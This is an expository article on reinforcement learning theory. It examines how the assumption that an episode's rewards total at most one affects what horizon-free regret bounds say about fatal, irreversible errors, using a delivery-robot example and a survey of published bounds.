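# Bounded episode returns, horizon-free regret and the cost of fatal errors

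## Episodes, returns and regret

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies programs that learn by acting. The program (the learner, or agent) takes an action, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more. Engineers use it for games, robots and fine-tuning language models. Theorists study how much reward a learner loses while it is still finding out how its surroundings work. They usually divide its experience into episodes, which are separate runs of one task, each from a fresh start. The strongest results also assume that the rewards in an episode never add up to more than one. Under that assumption, a learner that wrecks itself loses no more than one that merely fails to finish the task. It is therefore unclear how much the theorems imply about fatal errors, meaning actions that end all reward for the rest of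 the episode or do irreversible harm.

### A robot, two drop-off points and a stairwell

A small example introduces most of the terms. A robot delivers one parcel per episode in an office building. The states are the places or conditions it can be in, and there are $S = 10$ of them: the loading bay, a landing at the head of a stairwell, the front desk, four stretches of a back corridor, the mailroom, the foot of the stairwell, and a finished condition that it enters after handing over the parcel. In every state it has the same $A = 10$ actions: drive in one of eight compass directions, wait, or hand over the parcel. Handing over the parcel at the front desk gives a reward of 1, handing it over at the mailroom gives 0.8, and everything else gives 0.

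Transition probabilities describe how the robot moves between states. If it drives from the landing towards the front desk, it arrives with probability one half; otherwise it slips on a wet floor and falls down the stairs. If it drives towards the stairs, it always goes down them. Once at the foot of the stairwell, it stays there whatever action it takes. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. This is the Markov property, and a set of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards that has it is called a Markov decision process (MDP).

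Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, the horizon $H$, which is 20 here. A technician then fetches the robot, repairs it if necessary, and sets it down for the next run, usually in the loading bay. The learner is given the rewards but not the transition probabilities, so it has to learn about the wet floor from experience. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also assume known rewards and unknown transitions in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*.

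A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state and each step. The return is the total reward the robot collects in one episode, and the value of a policy, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is its expected return from the start state $s$. The policy that crosses the landing to the front desk has a return of 1 in half the episodes and 0 in the other half, so its value from the loading bay is 0.5. The policy that takes the back corridor always delivers to the mailroom, and its value is 0.8. No policy does better here, so the optimal value $V^{*}$ is 0.8.

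Given the transition probabilities, a computer finds the optimal value by working backwards from the last step. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to. Driving from the landing towards the desk is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, because the desk is worth 1 and the foot of the stairs is worth 0. The best policy also depends on the horizon. The trip to the mailroom takes six steps and the trip to the front desk takes three. If the episode lasted only five steps, the mailroom would be out of reach, and the best policy would be to drive to the front desk, despite falling down the stairs half the time.

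### Regret

Regret measures what the learner loses through its ignorance of the building. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, describe the standard of comparison as an omniscient agent that knows the environment in advance. Over $K$ episodes,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V^{*}(s_k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_k) \right),$$

where $s_k$ is the state in which episode $k$ starts and $\pi_k$ is the policy that the learner follows in it. Both values start from the same state, so an unlucky starting place does not count against the learner. Both are also expectations. A robot that chooses the route across the landing adds 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to the regret in that episode, whether or not it happens to slip. And in the five-step version of the task, the same route adds nothing at all, although the robot still ends up at the foot of the stairs every other time. Regret counts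 the shortfall against the best policy available, which is a different thing from counting falls.

The standard point of comparison for how small regret can be is the contextual bandit. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) treats it as an MDP with a horizon of one. Suppose the robot starts in one of the ten states, takes one action and receives a reward whose average it does not know, and the episode then ends. The next state does not matter, so the robot only has to find the action with the highest average reward in each state.

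A rough calculation gives the cost of finding it. There are $SA$ pairs of state and action, so each gets about $K/(SA)$ trials if the learner spreads them evenly. An average over $n$ trials is accurate to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, here $\sqrt{SA/K}$, and the learner cannot reliably tell apart two actions that differ by less than that. If it loses that much in each of $K$ episodes, the total is $\sqrt{SAK}$. With ten states, ten actions and a million episodes, each pair gets 10,000 trials, the error is about 0.01, and the regret comes to about 10,000. (This figure, like the others for the robot's million episodes, ignores constants and logarithms.)

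Every contextual bandit is an episodic reinforcement learning problem with one-step episodes. So no learner can guarantee regret of smaller order than $\sqrt{SAK}$ over $K$ episodes on all problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions. In *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) ask whether long episodes and unknown transitions make regret worse than this, and the horizon-free theorems answer this question. Theorists justify the bounded-total-reward assumption on the grounds that the comparison is fair only if the maximum total reward in a long episode is no larger than in a single bandit step.

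Textbooks often give the benchmark in another form. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives it as $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, as do Zamir and colleagues. Both allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so an episode's total can reach $H$, and both let the transition probabilities change from step to step. Dividing by $H$ rescales the maximum total reward to 1 and leaves $\sqrt{HSAK}$. The remaining $\sqrt{H}$ comes from having to learn a separate set of probabilities for every step, and Zhang and colleagues note that it is unavoidable in that setting. The factor does not arise for the robot, because its floor is as wet at step 15 as at step 3.

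### What sublinear regret leaves open

A bound of order $\sqrt{SAK}$ is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The robot's average loss falls from 0.01 after a million episodes to 0.001 after a hundred million, while its total loss rises from 10,000 to 100,000. Total loss can therefore grow forever even when regret is sublinear, and the bandit lower bound implies that no learner can avoid such growth on every problem.

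A regret bound also does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones, as Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Unifying PAC and Regret*. For the robot, a regret of 10,000 could mean a loss of 0.01 in each of the million episodes, or a fall down the stairs in a little over one episode in a hundred and a perfect delivery in all the others. Their own example is drug treatment, where rare severe complications and frequent mild side effects can add up to the same regret. They write that even an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

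Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret on every two-armed bandit (a choice between two actions with unknown average rewards) and a finite limit on its number of appreciable mistakes. Suppose a learner stops trying one arm after a finite number of plays. In another bandit, where the abandoned arm is the better one, the same poor early results have some chance of occurring. The learner would then stay with the worse arm forever, so its expected regret would grow in proportion to $K$. To avoid this, it must keep returning to both arms forever, which means repeatedly choosing the worse one.

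The same reasoning applies to the landing. If the floor were a little drier, the front desk would be the better destination, and no finite number of slips completely rules out a floor that dry. A learner whose expected regret is sublinear in every possible building therefore keeps crossing the landing, but less and less often.

Dann and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, Uniform-PAC (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limits the number of episodes with a loss above $\varepsilon$, for every $\varepsilon$ at once, with probability $1-\delta$. A learner that meets this criterion may give up the landing for good. But the guarantee may fail, with a small probability of at most $\delta$, for instance because the learner has abandoned the better route and never tries it again.

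### Optimism under uncertainty

Most algorithms that come near the benchmark rely on optimism in the face of uncertainty. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes the general method, in which the learner finds the most favourable environment that is still plausible given the data and acts as if it were real. The standard version for episodic MDPs is UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), from *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes, adds to each action's estimated value a bonus that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries, and takes the action with the highest sum. An untried action has an infinite bonus, which the algorithm caps at the largest possible return. With a bonus of exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$, a robot that already knows the mailroom route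 well drives straight at the stairs twice before the sum for that action (0 + 0.71) drops below 0.8. It crosses the wet landing about twelve times, with about six falls, before the sum for that route drops below 0.8. The published bonuses also contain a logarithm of the number of episodes, which raises both counts. The learner has no data showing that an action is fatal until it takes that action.

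Dropping optimism does not remove the difficulty. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) treat it as fundamental to the whole field, because a learner discovers an option's consequences only by choosing it. Zamir and colleagues' algorithm deliberately lets its estimates sometimes fall below the true values, but its bonus for an untried action is still large enough to raise that action's estimate to the maximum possible value.

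This much trial and error is acceptable because optimistic algorithms assume that later gains can offset early mistakes, as Liaw and Plaut (2025) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn*. The standard theory of MDPs secures this by assuming that rewards are bounded and that either the environment resets after each episode or the learner can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) say in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that there is no such thing as real danger if the learner can always get from any state to any other. The delivery robot cannot climb back up the stairs, so it depends entirely on the technician.

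### Kinds of evidence

If an episode's return always lies between zero and one, a single fatal error, such as a fall, can add at most one to the regret. This bound follows from the definitions alone, so no experiment could overturn it. It does not establish whether a real staircase fits those definitions.

An upper-bound proof shows that a particular algorithm's regret stays below a stated figure on every environment in a certain class, usually with probability at least $1-\delta$. Zamir and colleagues note that when the bound fails, one can do little but assume the worst possible regret. The bound does not predict the actual regret, which may be lower.

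The constants can also be very large. Chen and colleagues' proof for UCBVI contains a factor of 40,000 times the cube of $\log_2 K$, multiplied by further logarithms. When $K$ is smaller than $SAH^2$ times that factor, the proof uses only the trivial bound that regret cannot exceed the total available reward. The robot's million episodes are far below that threshold, so this trivial bound is all the proof gives for them. The figure of 10,000 therefore indicates how regret scales, but it is not a guarantee for this robot.

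A lower bound shows that every algorithm has at least a certain amount of regret in some environment, which the proof constructs to be hard. No cleverer method can therefore beat the bound in every environment. The bound implies little about an ordinary office building, and the regret need not come from falls.

Other proofs do not assume that losses are bounded. Liaw and Plaut, for instance, allow a single action to cause an arbitrarily large loss and let the learner abstain. Results like theirs identify extra assumptions under which learning without ruin is possible.

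Experiments and incident records show what particular systems did. A simulator gives an exact count of falls, but in a building designed for the experiment. Incident records cover real damage. They include only the damage that someone noticed and reported, and seldom the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

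## What a total reward of at most one says about a fatal error

After a fatal error, the learner loses whatever reward it could still have collected in that episode. The size of the loss depends on which of three scales theorists use for the rewards.

### Three scales for the reward

On the textbook scale, each step gives a reward of at most 1, so an action on step $h$ that ends all reward loses at most $H-h+1$, one unit for that step and each later one. Dividing every reward by $H$ gives uniformly bounded reward, where each step gives at most $1/H$ and the whole episode at most 1. A fatal error then loses at most the fraction of the episode that remains. Bounded total reward drops the limit on single steps and requires only that no step reward is negative and that the rewards of an episode never add up to more than 1, whatever the learner does. One step can give the entire 1, so a fatal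 error on the last step can lose as much reward as one on the first.

For the robot's horizon of 20 steps, the largest possible losses are these:

| Scale | Reward per step | Fatal error on step 1 | On step 11 | On step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step rewards up to 1 | 0 to 1 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Uniformly bounded reward | 0 to 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Bounded total reward | 0 to 1, at most 1 per episode | 1 | 1 | 1 |

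Step rewards up to 1 and uniformly bounded reward describe the same tasks in different units. Both suit tasks where reward accumulates steadily, such as a patrol on which a robot receives the same reward for every step it completes upright. If the robot falls down the stairs at the end of its shift, it loses almost none of its total reward.

The delivery robot receives its reward of 1 in a single step, which is twenty times what uniformly bounded reward allows per step. To meet that limit, the designer has to divide the rewards by 20, so that the front desk gives 0.05 and the mailroom 0.04. A regret bound of 10,000 on that scale is a bound of 200,000 in the robot's original units. According to Zhang and colleagues, this conversion in general adds a factor of $H$ to the regret and a factor of $H^2$ to the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy.

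Bounding only the total reward avoids the conversion. Every task with uniformly bounded reward also satisfies this bound, so a theorem that needs only a bounded total covers more tasks and is harder to prove. The bound also allows a larger penalty for late accidents, since a fall on the last step may reduce the total reward by 1 instead of 0.05.

The total reward is at most 1 in every possible run of the episode, not just on average. A robot that has collected $c$ so far can therefore collect at most $1-c$ in the remaining steps. Once it has collected 1, it can gain no more, so it has no future reward to lose. Suppose the robot stayed at the front desk after the handover instead of entering its finished condition. It would have its full reward after three steps, with seventeen steps to go. It could then drive back to the landing and down the stairs without losing any reward, and this policy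 would have the same regret as one that delivers the parcel and waits.

A designer who cares about the robot's condition after the delivery could give a reward of 0.5 for the delivery and 0.5 for being upright on step 20. A fall after the delivery would then lower the total reward by 0.5. But the delivery would be worth half as much as before, and any reward for something else the designer wanted to protect would have to come out of the same total.

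### Where the convention comes from

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, divided the expected return by the horizon so that it always lay between 0 and 1. Theorists count how many samples a learner needs before its policy comes within some $\varepsilon$ of the best one. If a return can reach 20, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is one part in 200, but if it can reach 2,000, the same $\varepsilon$ is one part in 20,000. The longer task then looks harder partly because the theorist has demanded more precision. Kakade's division avoids this by making $\varepsilon$ a fraction of the largest possible return, whatever the horizon. Kakade made this argument for tasks that never end and in which later rewards count for less, but it works equally well for episodes.

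Kakade's scale uses uniformly bounded rewards. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) instead require the rewards of an episode to add up to a number between 0 and 1 for any sequence of actions. They give no reason for this, but it fits their model, which covers tasks where the learner sees something like a camera image instead of a short list of states, and which becomes a contextual bandit when the horizon is one.

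Jiang and Agarwal (2018) gave the explicit reasons in *Open Problem*, where they posed a question to other theorists. Long tasks are thought to be difficult, yet the best bounds on the number of episodes hardly depended on the horizon. Jiang and Agarwal suspected that the technical assumptions behind these bounds "might have hidden away the challenges of long horizons".

Wang and colleagues describe two assumptions behind the earlier bounds. The first is that $\varepsilon$ is below $1/H$, the most reward a single step can give when rewards are uniformly bounded. The bounds were tight only in that range. A walking robot that makes a thousand decisions per episode would have to come within a thousandth of the best possible return, and this much precision is seldom interesting in control tasks. The second is that rewards are uniformly bounded, which excludes sparse rewards such as a single payment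 for delivering a parcel, though sparse-reward tasks are often regarded as the hard ones. Jiang and Agarwal therefore argued for limiting only the total reward. They conjectured that the number of episodes needed would then have to grow in proportion to the horizon. Wang and colleagues disproved this two years later with a bound that grows only with $\log H$.

Theorists relaxed the limit on single-step rewards to make the learner's problem harder. As a by-product, a fall can lose the learner at most 1 in reward. The fair comparison with bandits and the room for sparse rewards are both unrelated to damage.

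### Why the rewards must not be negative

A wrecked robot collects nothing for the rest of the episode. This is the worst possible outcome only because no reward is below zero.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an idealised agent that knows the probabilities in its environment and maximises its total future reward. It models death as a state that the agent never leaves and that gives a reward of 0 forever. If no reward is negative and at least one available action is worth more than 0, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it, because that action is worth 0. If all rewards outside the death state are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

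Shifting the agent's rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 reverses its behaviour, because the reward for being dead stays at 0. Martin and colleagues describe the reward range as a parameter of the agent's drive to preserve itself. The effect disappears if the designer gives death its own explicit reward and shifts it with the rest, since adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best.

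The delivery robot shows how easily this can happen. Suppose an office manager subtracts 0.1 from its reward for every step until it delivers the parcel or falls. The mailroom route takes six steps and is now worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The route across the landing is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if the robot arrives and −0.2 if it slips on the second step, or 0.25 on average. The best policy is now to cross the landing, even though the robot falls half the time. If nobody is in to take the parcel, the best policy is to drive straight down the stairs, because this gives a total reward of −0.2, while staying upright for twenty steps gives −2.

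If the penalty continues at the foot of the stairs, a slip brings a total penalty of 2, the landing route has a value of −0.65, and the robot again goes to the mailroom. When nobody is in, every policy brings a penalty of 2, so the robot has no reason to prefer the stairs.

However, non-negative rewards do not make an agent cautious. Martin and colleagues' result covers only actions that are certain to be fatal, not those that might be. In the five-step version of the robot's task, all rewards are non-negative, and the best policy still crosses the wet floor.

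An agent with only one life also has trouble learning about death. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk, whatever the true danger. Only its own death could correct this belief, and it learns nothing from dying. The delivery robot does not have this problem, because the technician picks it up after each fall, so it can use the fall to update its estimate of how wet the floor is.

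### Putting a price on the fall

The cap of 1 treats a fall as no worse than a missed delivery. Suppose the building's owner disagrees and values a fall at 1,000 perfect deliveries, perhaps because the robot might land on someone. Call this cost $C$. Ordinary returns still lie between 0 and 1, but an episode with a fall can now end at $-C$, outside the range that the theorems allow. Adding $C$ to every return $x$ and dividing by $1+C$ restores it:

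$$x' = \frac{x + C}{1 + C}.$$

With $C = 1{,}000$, a fall without a delivery moves from −1,000 to 0, an uneventful episode without a delivery moves from 0 to 0.999, and a perfect delivery stays at 1. The shift raises the value of every policy by the same amount, so it cancels out of the regret. The division makes the regret smaller by a factor of $1+C$, and anyone who wants the result in the owner's units has to multiply by that factor again. A bound of order $\sqrt{SAK}$ on the new scale becomes

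$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) \lesssim (1+C)\sqrt{SAK}.$$

For the robot's million episodes, the bound rises from 10,000 to about 10 million in the owner's units, or about 10 per episode. A robot that waits in the loading bay never falls, and it loses at most 1 per episode because a perfect episode earns only 1. The learner's guarantee is therefore about ten times worse than that of a robot that does nothing.

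The bound on average regret per episode is $(1+C)\sqrt{SA/K}$, which falls below 1 only when $K$ exceeds $(1+C)^2SA$, or about 100 million episodes. It grows roughly with the square of $C$, so if one fall offset a million deliveries, the threshold would be about $10^{14}$ episodes.

The numbers are so bad because, in Kakade's reading, $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the largest possible return. After a million episodes, the bound allows an average error of 0.01 on the rescaled task. That error used to mean a hundredth of a delivery, but now means a hundredth of 1,001. A mailroom delivery is worth only 0.0008 on the new scale, far below this error, so the bound is compatible with a robot that avoids the stairs and never delivers a parcel.

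### A penalty written as a lost bonus

The rescaling above applies to whole returns, but the theorems also require the reward at every step to be non-negative. A penalty of 1,000 at the moment of the fall violates this, so the designer has to turn the penalty into a bonus that the robot forfeits by falling. With $C = 1{,}000$, the robot receives 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999, for being upright at the end of the episode, and 1/1,001, or about 0.001, for a delivery to the front desk. All rewards are now non-negative and add up to at most 1. A robot that delivers and then falls keeps the 0.001 but loses the 0.999, so a fall after the delivery now lowers the return.

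A bonus given only at the end of the episode does not directly fit Zhang and colleagues' setting, where the reward depends on the state and the action but not on the step. Being upright on step 20 is the same state as being upright on step 3. The designer can add a step counter to the state, but this turns 10 states into 200 and raises $\sqrt{SAK}$ from 10,000 to about 45,000. A theorem that allows known rewards to vary from step to step would make the counter unnecessary.

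Alternatively, the designer can give a twentieth of the bonus for every step that the robot completes upright. This needs no counter, but it makes the loss from a fall depend again on the fraction of the episode that remains. In the owner's units each upright step is worth 50, so a fall on the second step loses 950 and a fall on the last step loses 50.

### A check on the scale

The factor $1+C$ comes from simple algebra, but a published theorem contains it in another form. EULER is an optimistic algorithm for episodic MDPs that Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, designed to do better on easier problems without being told that they are easier. They define $\mathcal{G}$ as the largest return that any policy can ever collect in one episode. With $T = KH$ as the total number of steps, the leading term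 of their regret bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{G}^2}{H}\,SAT} = \mathcal{G}\sqrt{SAK}.$$

The largest return, $\mathcal{G}$, multiplies the bandit benchmark. If every step can give a reward of 1, $\mathcal{G}$ can be as large as $H$, and the leading term for the robot's twenty steps is 200,000. If the total reward is at most 1, the leading term is 10,000.

The theorem requires average step rewards between 0 and 1, so a twenty-step episode can return at most 20, and a penalty of 1,000 for a fall does not fit without rescaling. The choice of scale does not affect the result. If the designer rescales the returns to the range from 0 to $\mathcal{G}$, one unit on the new scale equals $(1+C)/\mathcal{G}$ of the owner's units. Multiplying this by $\mathcal{G}\sqrt{SAK}$ gives $(1+C)\sqrt{SAK}$ again.

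EULER's bound also has a second term that does not grow with the number of episodes or shrink with $\mathcal{G}$. For the robot, this term is about 970,000, almost as much as a million episodes with returns of at most 1 can lose in total. The theorem therefore confirms how the scale enters the bound, but it does not guarantee a total of 10 million for this robot.

Zanette and Brunskill prove another bound for the same algorithm. This bound uses the variance of what happens after an action instead of the largest return. It does not help on the wet landing, where the next state is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. That is the largest variance possible with a range of 1, and the leading term comes to about 22,000, which is more than 10,000. But in a building where every action always has the same result, the variance is zero and the term that grows with $\sqrt{K}$ disappears, no matter how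 large the penalty for a fall. The learner needs to see each result only once. The remaining term is still in rescaled units, so one has to multiply it by $1+C$.

### How good is the defence?

The convention is defensible. The bound of 1 is a choice of units, so any finite loss can be rescaled to fit it. Theorists also adopted it for statistical comparison with bandits. Kakade considers it sensible to aim for a good policy from few samples when the learner has a simulator or when poor performance during learning is acceptable.

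Long tasks remain statistically about as hard to learn as one-step tasks even when a fatal error carries a large penalty. If one action in a contextual bandit can incur a penalty of $C = 1{,}000$, the same rescaling applies there, and the benchmark also rises to $(1+C)\sqrt{SAK}$. Regret in both settings is then about a thousand times larger.

Rescaling also changes the robot's eventual behavior as intended. In the five-step version of the task, a penalty of 1,000 for falling makes the crossing worth −499.5 on average, so the best policy is to stay in the loading bay.

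The penalty has much less effect on what the robot does while it is learning. Without a penalty for the fall, the simplified optimistic learner drove straight at the stairs twice and crossed the wet landing about twelve times. With a penalty of 1,000, the mailroom route is worth 0.9998 on the new scale and the crossing 0.5. The learner then crosses about five times and still drives straight at the stairs twice. Raising the penalty to a million leaves both counts unchanged. However large the penalty, an untried action might be worth 1 on the new scale, so the learner still has to try it.

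Two of the seven trips are certain to end in a fall, and about half of the five crossings do too, so the robot falls four or five times and loses about 4,500 in the owner's units. This is far less than the 10 million in the bound, partly because the example ignores logarithms and has only two dangerous actions. But the owner can't reduce the number of early falls by setting a larger penalty for each one.

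The designer also has to estimate the loss from a fatal error in advance, in order to choose the scale that puts the rewards between 0 and 1. EULER does not require $\mathcal{G}$ as an input, but it does require this scaling. If the owner puts the loss from a fall at 1,000 and it turns out to be 5,000, the rescaled return of that episode is about −4, and the theorem no longer applies. If no finite number covers the loss, no rescaling can restore the cap.

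## Upper-bound proofs: regret that does not grow with episode length

Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that, when the total reward is at most 1, there are tasks on which every learner needs about $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. The matching regret is $\sqrt{SAHK}$. For the delivery robot, that would be about 45,000 after a million episodes, compared with 10,000 in a contextual bandit. If the robot's episodes lasted 2,000 steps, it would be about 450,000.

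The conjecture was wrong. A series of upper bounds, the latest from July 2026, has removed first the factor $\sqrt{H}$ and then all dependence on $H$. The proofs rely at several points on an episode's return being at most 1.

### The sequence of results

When Jiang and Agarwal wrote, and for two years afterwards, the best algorithms, including EULER, already had regret bounds with a leading term close to $\sqrt{SAK}$. But the burn-in terms in these bounds, which do not grow with $K$ and dominate early on, grew at least in proportion to $H$. Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that such bounds are trivial unless there are many more episodes than steps in an episode.

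Wang and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a bound that avoids this. The bound is $S^5A^4/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, times logarithms that include $\log H$. Their learner builds a finite list of policies, fine enough to include a nearly optimal one, and evaluates every policy on the list in a simulator. The list is so long that the running time is exponential.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) then introduced Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP), an optimistic algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{SAK} + S^2A$, times logarithmic factors that include $\log H$, so it is nearly horizon-free. The bound comes close to the bandit benchmark once $K$ exceeds $S^3A$, which is 10,000 episodes for the robot.

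Even $\log H$ becomes large if the episodes are long enough, and with $H = 2^K$ it is as large as the number of episodes. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to remove $H$ from the bound completely. Their learner collects data by running every stationary policy, meaning every policy that takes the same action in a given state at every step. The robot has ten actions in each of ten states, so it has ten billion stationary policies, and the number of episodes the learner needs grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, replaced the exponential with a large polynomial, with a regret bound of $\sqrt{S^9A^3K}$. Li and Yang (2023), in *Horizon-Free Learning for Markov Decision Processes and Games*, further reduced the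 number of episodes needed. In July 2026 Zhou and colleagues reached the bandit leading term $\sqrt{SAK}$ without any $H$, but with a burn-in term of $S^8A^3$.

The table omits constants and all logarithms except $\log H$. Its last column gives the number of episodes for a robot with ten states and ten actions to come within 0.1 of the best policy.

| Year | Source | Regret after $K$ episodes | Episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ | Growth with $H$ | Robot, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
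|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Jiang and Agarwal (conjectured lower bound) | $\sqrt{SAHK}$ | $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ | linear in episodes | 200,000 |
| 2020 | Wang and colleagues | no bound | $S^5A^4/\varepsilon^3$ | logarithmic | $10^{12}$ |
| 2020 | Zhang and colleagues, MVP | $\sqrt{SAK} + S^2A$ | $SA/\varepsilon^2 + S^2A/\varepsilon$ | logarithmic | 20,000 |
| 2021 | Li, Wang and Yang | no bound | $(SA)^{O(S)}/\varepsilon^5$ | none | $10^{25}$, if the exponent is $S$ |
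| 2022 | Zhang and colleagues | $\sqrt{S^9A^3K}$ | $S^9A^3/\varepsilon^2$ | none | $10^{14}$ |
| 2023 | Li and Yang | no bound | $S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + S^9A^3/\varepsilon$ | none | $10^{13}$ |
| 2026 | Zhou and colleagues | $\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3$ | $SA/\varepsilon^2 + S^8A^3/\varepsilon$ | none | $10^{12}$ |
| | Contextual-bandit lower bound | $\sqrt{SAK}$ | $SA/\varepsilon^2$ | none | 10,000 |

For a robot this small, MVP has by far the best guarantee, although it is one of the oldest results in the table. The later theorems are meant for extremely long episodes.

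Some entries have no regret bound, which matters when errors can be fatal. A regret bound also bounds the number of episodes needed to find a good policy, because a policy drawn at random from those the learner has used falls short of the optimal one, on average, by the average regret per episode. The reverse does not hold, because a bound on the number of episodes concerns only the policy the learner ends up with. A robot could go down the stairs in every episode before then and still satisfy the bound.

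According to Zhou and colleagues, theorists have extended related ideas to learning from a fixed dataset, to tasks that last until the learner reaches a goal, and to linear mixture MDPs, whose transition probabilities combine known models in unknown proportions.

### From optimism to a sum of bonuses

The proof for MVP starts like most proofs for optimistic algorithms. If the learner's estimated values, bonuses included, are never below the true optimal values, then the regret of an episode is at most the estimated value of the starting state minus the true value of the learner's policy. Each step adds to this difference, because the learner overestimates what follows its action by roughly the size of the bonus. The total regret is therefore at most about the sum of the bonuses over all the steps the learner takes, so the bonuses must be small.

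A bonus has to cover the likely error in one estimate, the average value of the next state. As in EULER's variance-based bound, this error depends on how uncertain the next state is. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result in probability, makes this precise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}\,\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n},$$

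where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the next state's value, a quarter for the landing and zero for the corridor. MVP's bonus has the same shape:

$$b = 51\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\iota}{n}} + 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\hat r\,\iota}{n}} + 60\,\frac{\iota}{n}, \qquad \iota = \ln(2/\delta).$$

The middle term covers the error in the estimated reward $\hat r$, and the constants 51 and 60 are rounded. The confidence bounds in the proof must all hold at once, so the proof divides $\delta$ among about five million possible failures for the robot's million episodes. For the theorem to hold with probability 99 per cent, $\iota$ is about 21.

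With those numbers, the last term alone stays above 1 until $n$ exceeds about 1,250, and the algorithm updates its counts only when they reach a power of two. The estimated value of driving straight down the stairs therefore stays at the maximum until the robot has done it 2,048 times, whereas the simplified learner with a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ drove down them twice.

MVP's main novelty is the choice of constants in its bonus. The learner does not know the optimal values, so it has to compute the variance from its own estimates, and raising the estimated value of a next state can then lower the estimated value of an action. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to states with estimated values of 0.2 and 0, and the bonus is twice the standard deviation. The action's estimated value is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the estimate for the worse state rises from 0 to 0.1, the average rises to 0.15,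 but the standard deviation halves and the bonus drops to 0.1, so the action's estimated value falls to 0.25. Because the learner computes its values backwards from the last step, this could push an estimate below the true value at some step.

Earlier algorithms dealt with this by adding correction terms to the bonus. Keeping those terms small required next-step estimates accurate to about $\varepsilon/H$, which introduced $H$ into their bounds. Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead used a bonus that, in their proof, is at least the larger of $\tfrac{20}{3}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\,\iota/n}$ and $\tfrac{400}{9}\,\iota/n$. Because 400/9 is the square of 20/3, the variance term is the larger one only when the variance is high enough that raising a next state's value can never lower the sum of the expected next-state value and the bonus. Optimistic estimates for the next step therefore give optimistic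 estimates for the current one, all the way back to the first step.

### Why the variance of a whole episode stays below one

Apart from smaller terms, the regret is now a sum over all $KH$ steps of quantities like $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_t/n_t}$, where $n_t$ is the number of times the learner had already tried the action it took at step $t$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits the sum into two factors:

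$$\sum_t \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t}{n_t}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}_t}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\sum_t \frac{1}{n_t}}.$$

Each pair of state and action contributes 1 + ½ + ⅓ and so on to the sum of inverse counts, which therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of visits. If the robot's 20 million steps fall evenly on its 100 pairs, each pair contributes about 13 and the total is about 1,280.

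The sum of variances is much smaller than the bound obtained by treating each step separately, because an episode whose return never exceeds 1 cannot be highly uncertain at every step. Values between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most ¼, so the step-by-step bound is $KH/4$ in total. Using it would put a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ into the regret and give exactly the rate that Jiang and Agarwal conjectured.

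As the robot follows a fixed policy through an episode, its return can be forecast at each step by adding the reward so far to the expected reward still to come. The forecast starts at the policy's value and ends at the actual return. Each step changes it by an amount that averages zero, and the variances of such changes add up, so the expected sum of the step variances equals the variance of the return. Because the return is between 0 and 1, its variance is at most ¼, however long the episode is.

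An episode can still contain many uncertain steps, but each must then affect the return less. Twenty independent coin tosses worth 1/20 each have a total variance of 1/80. A single toss for the full reward, like the robot's step on the wet landing, has a variance of ¼, which is the maximum for the whole episode.

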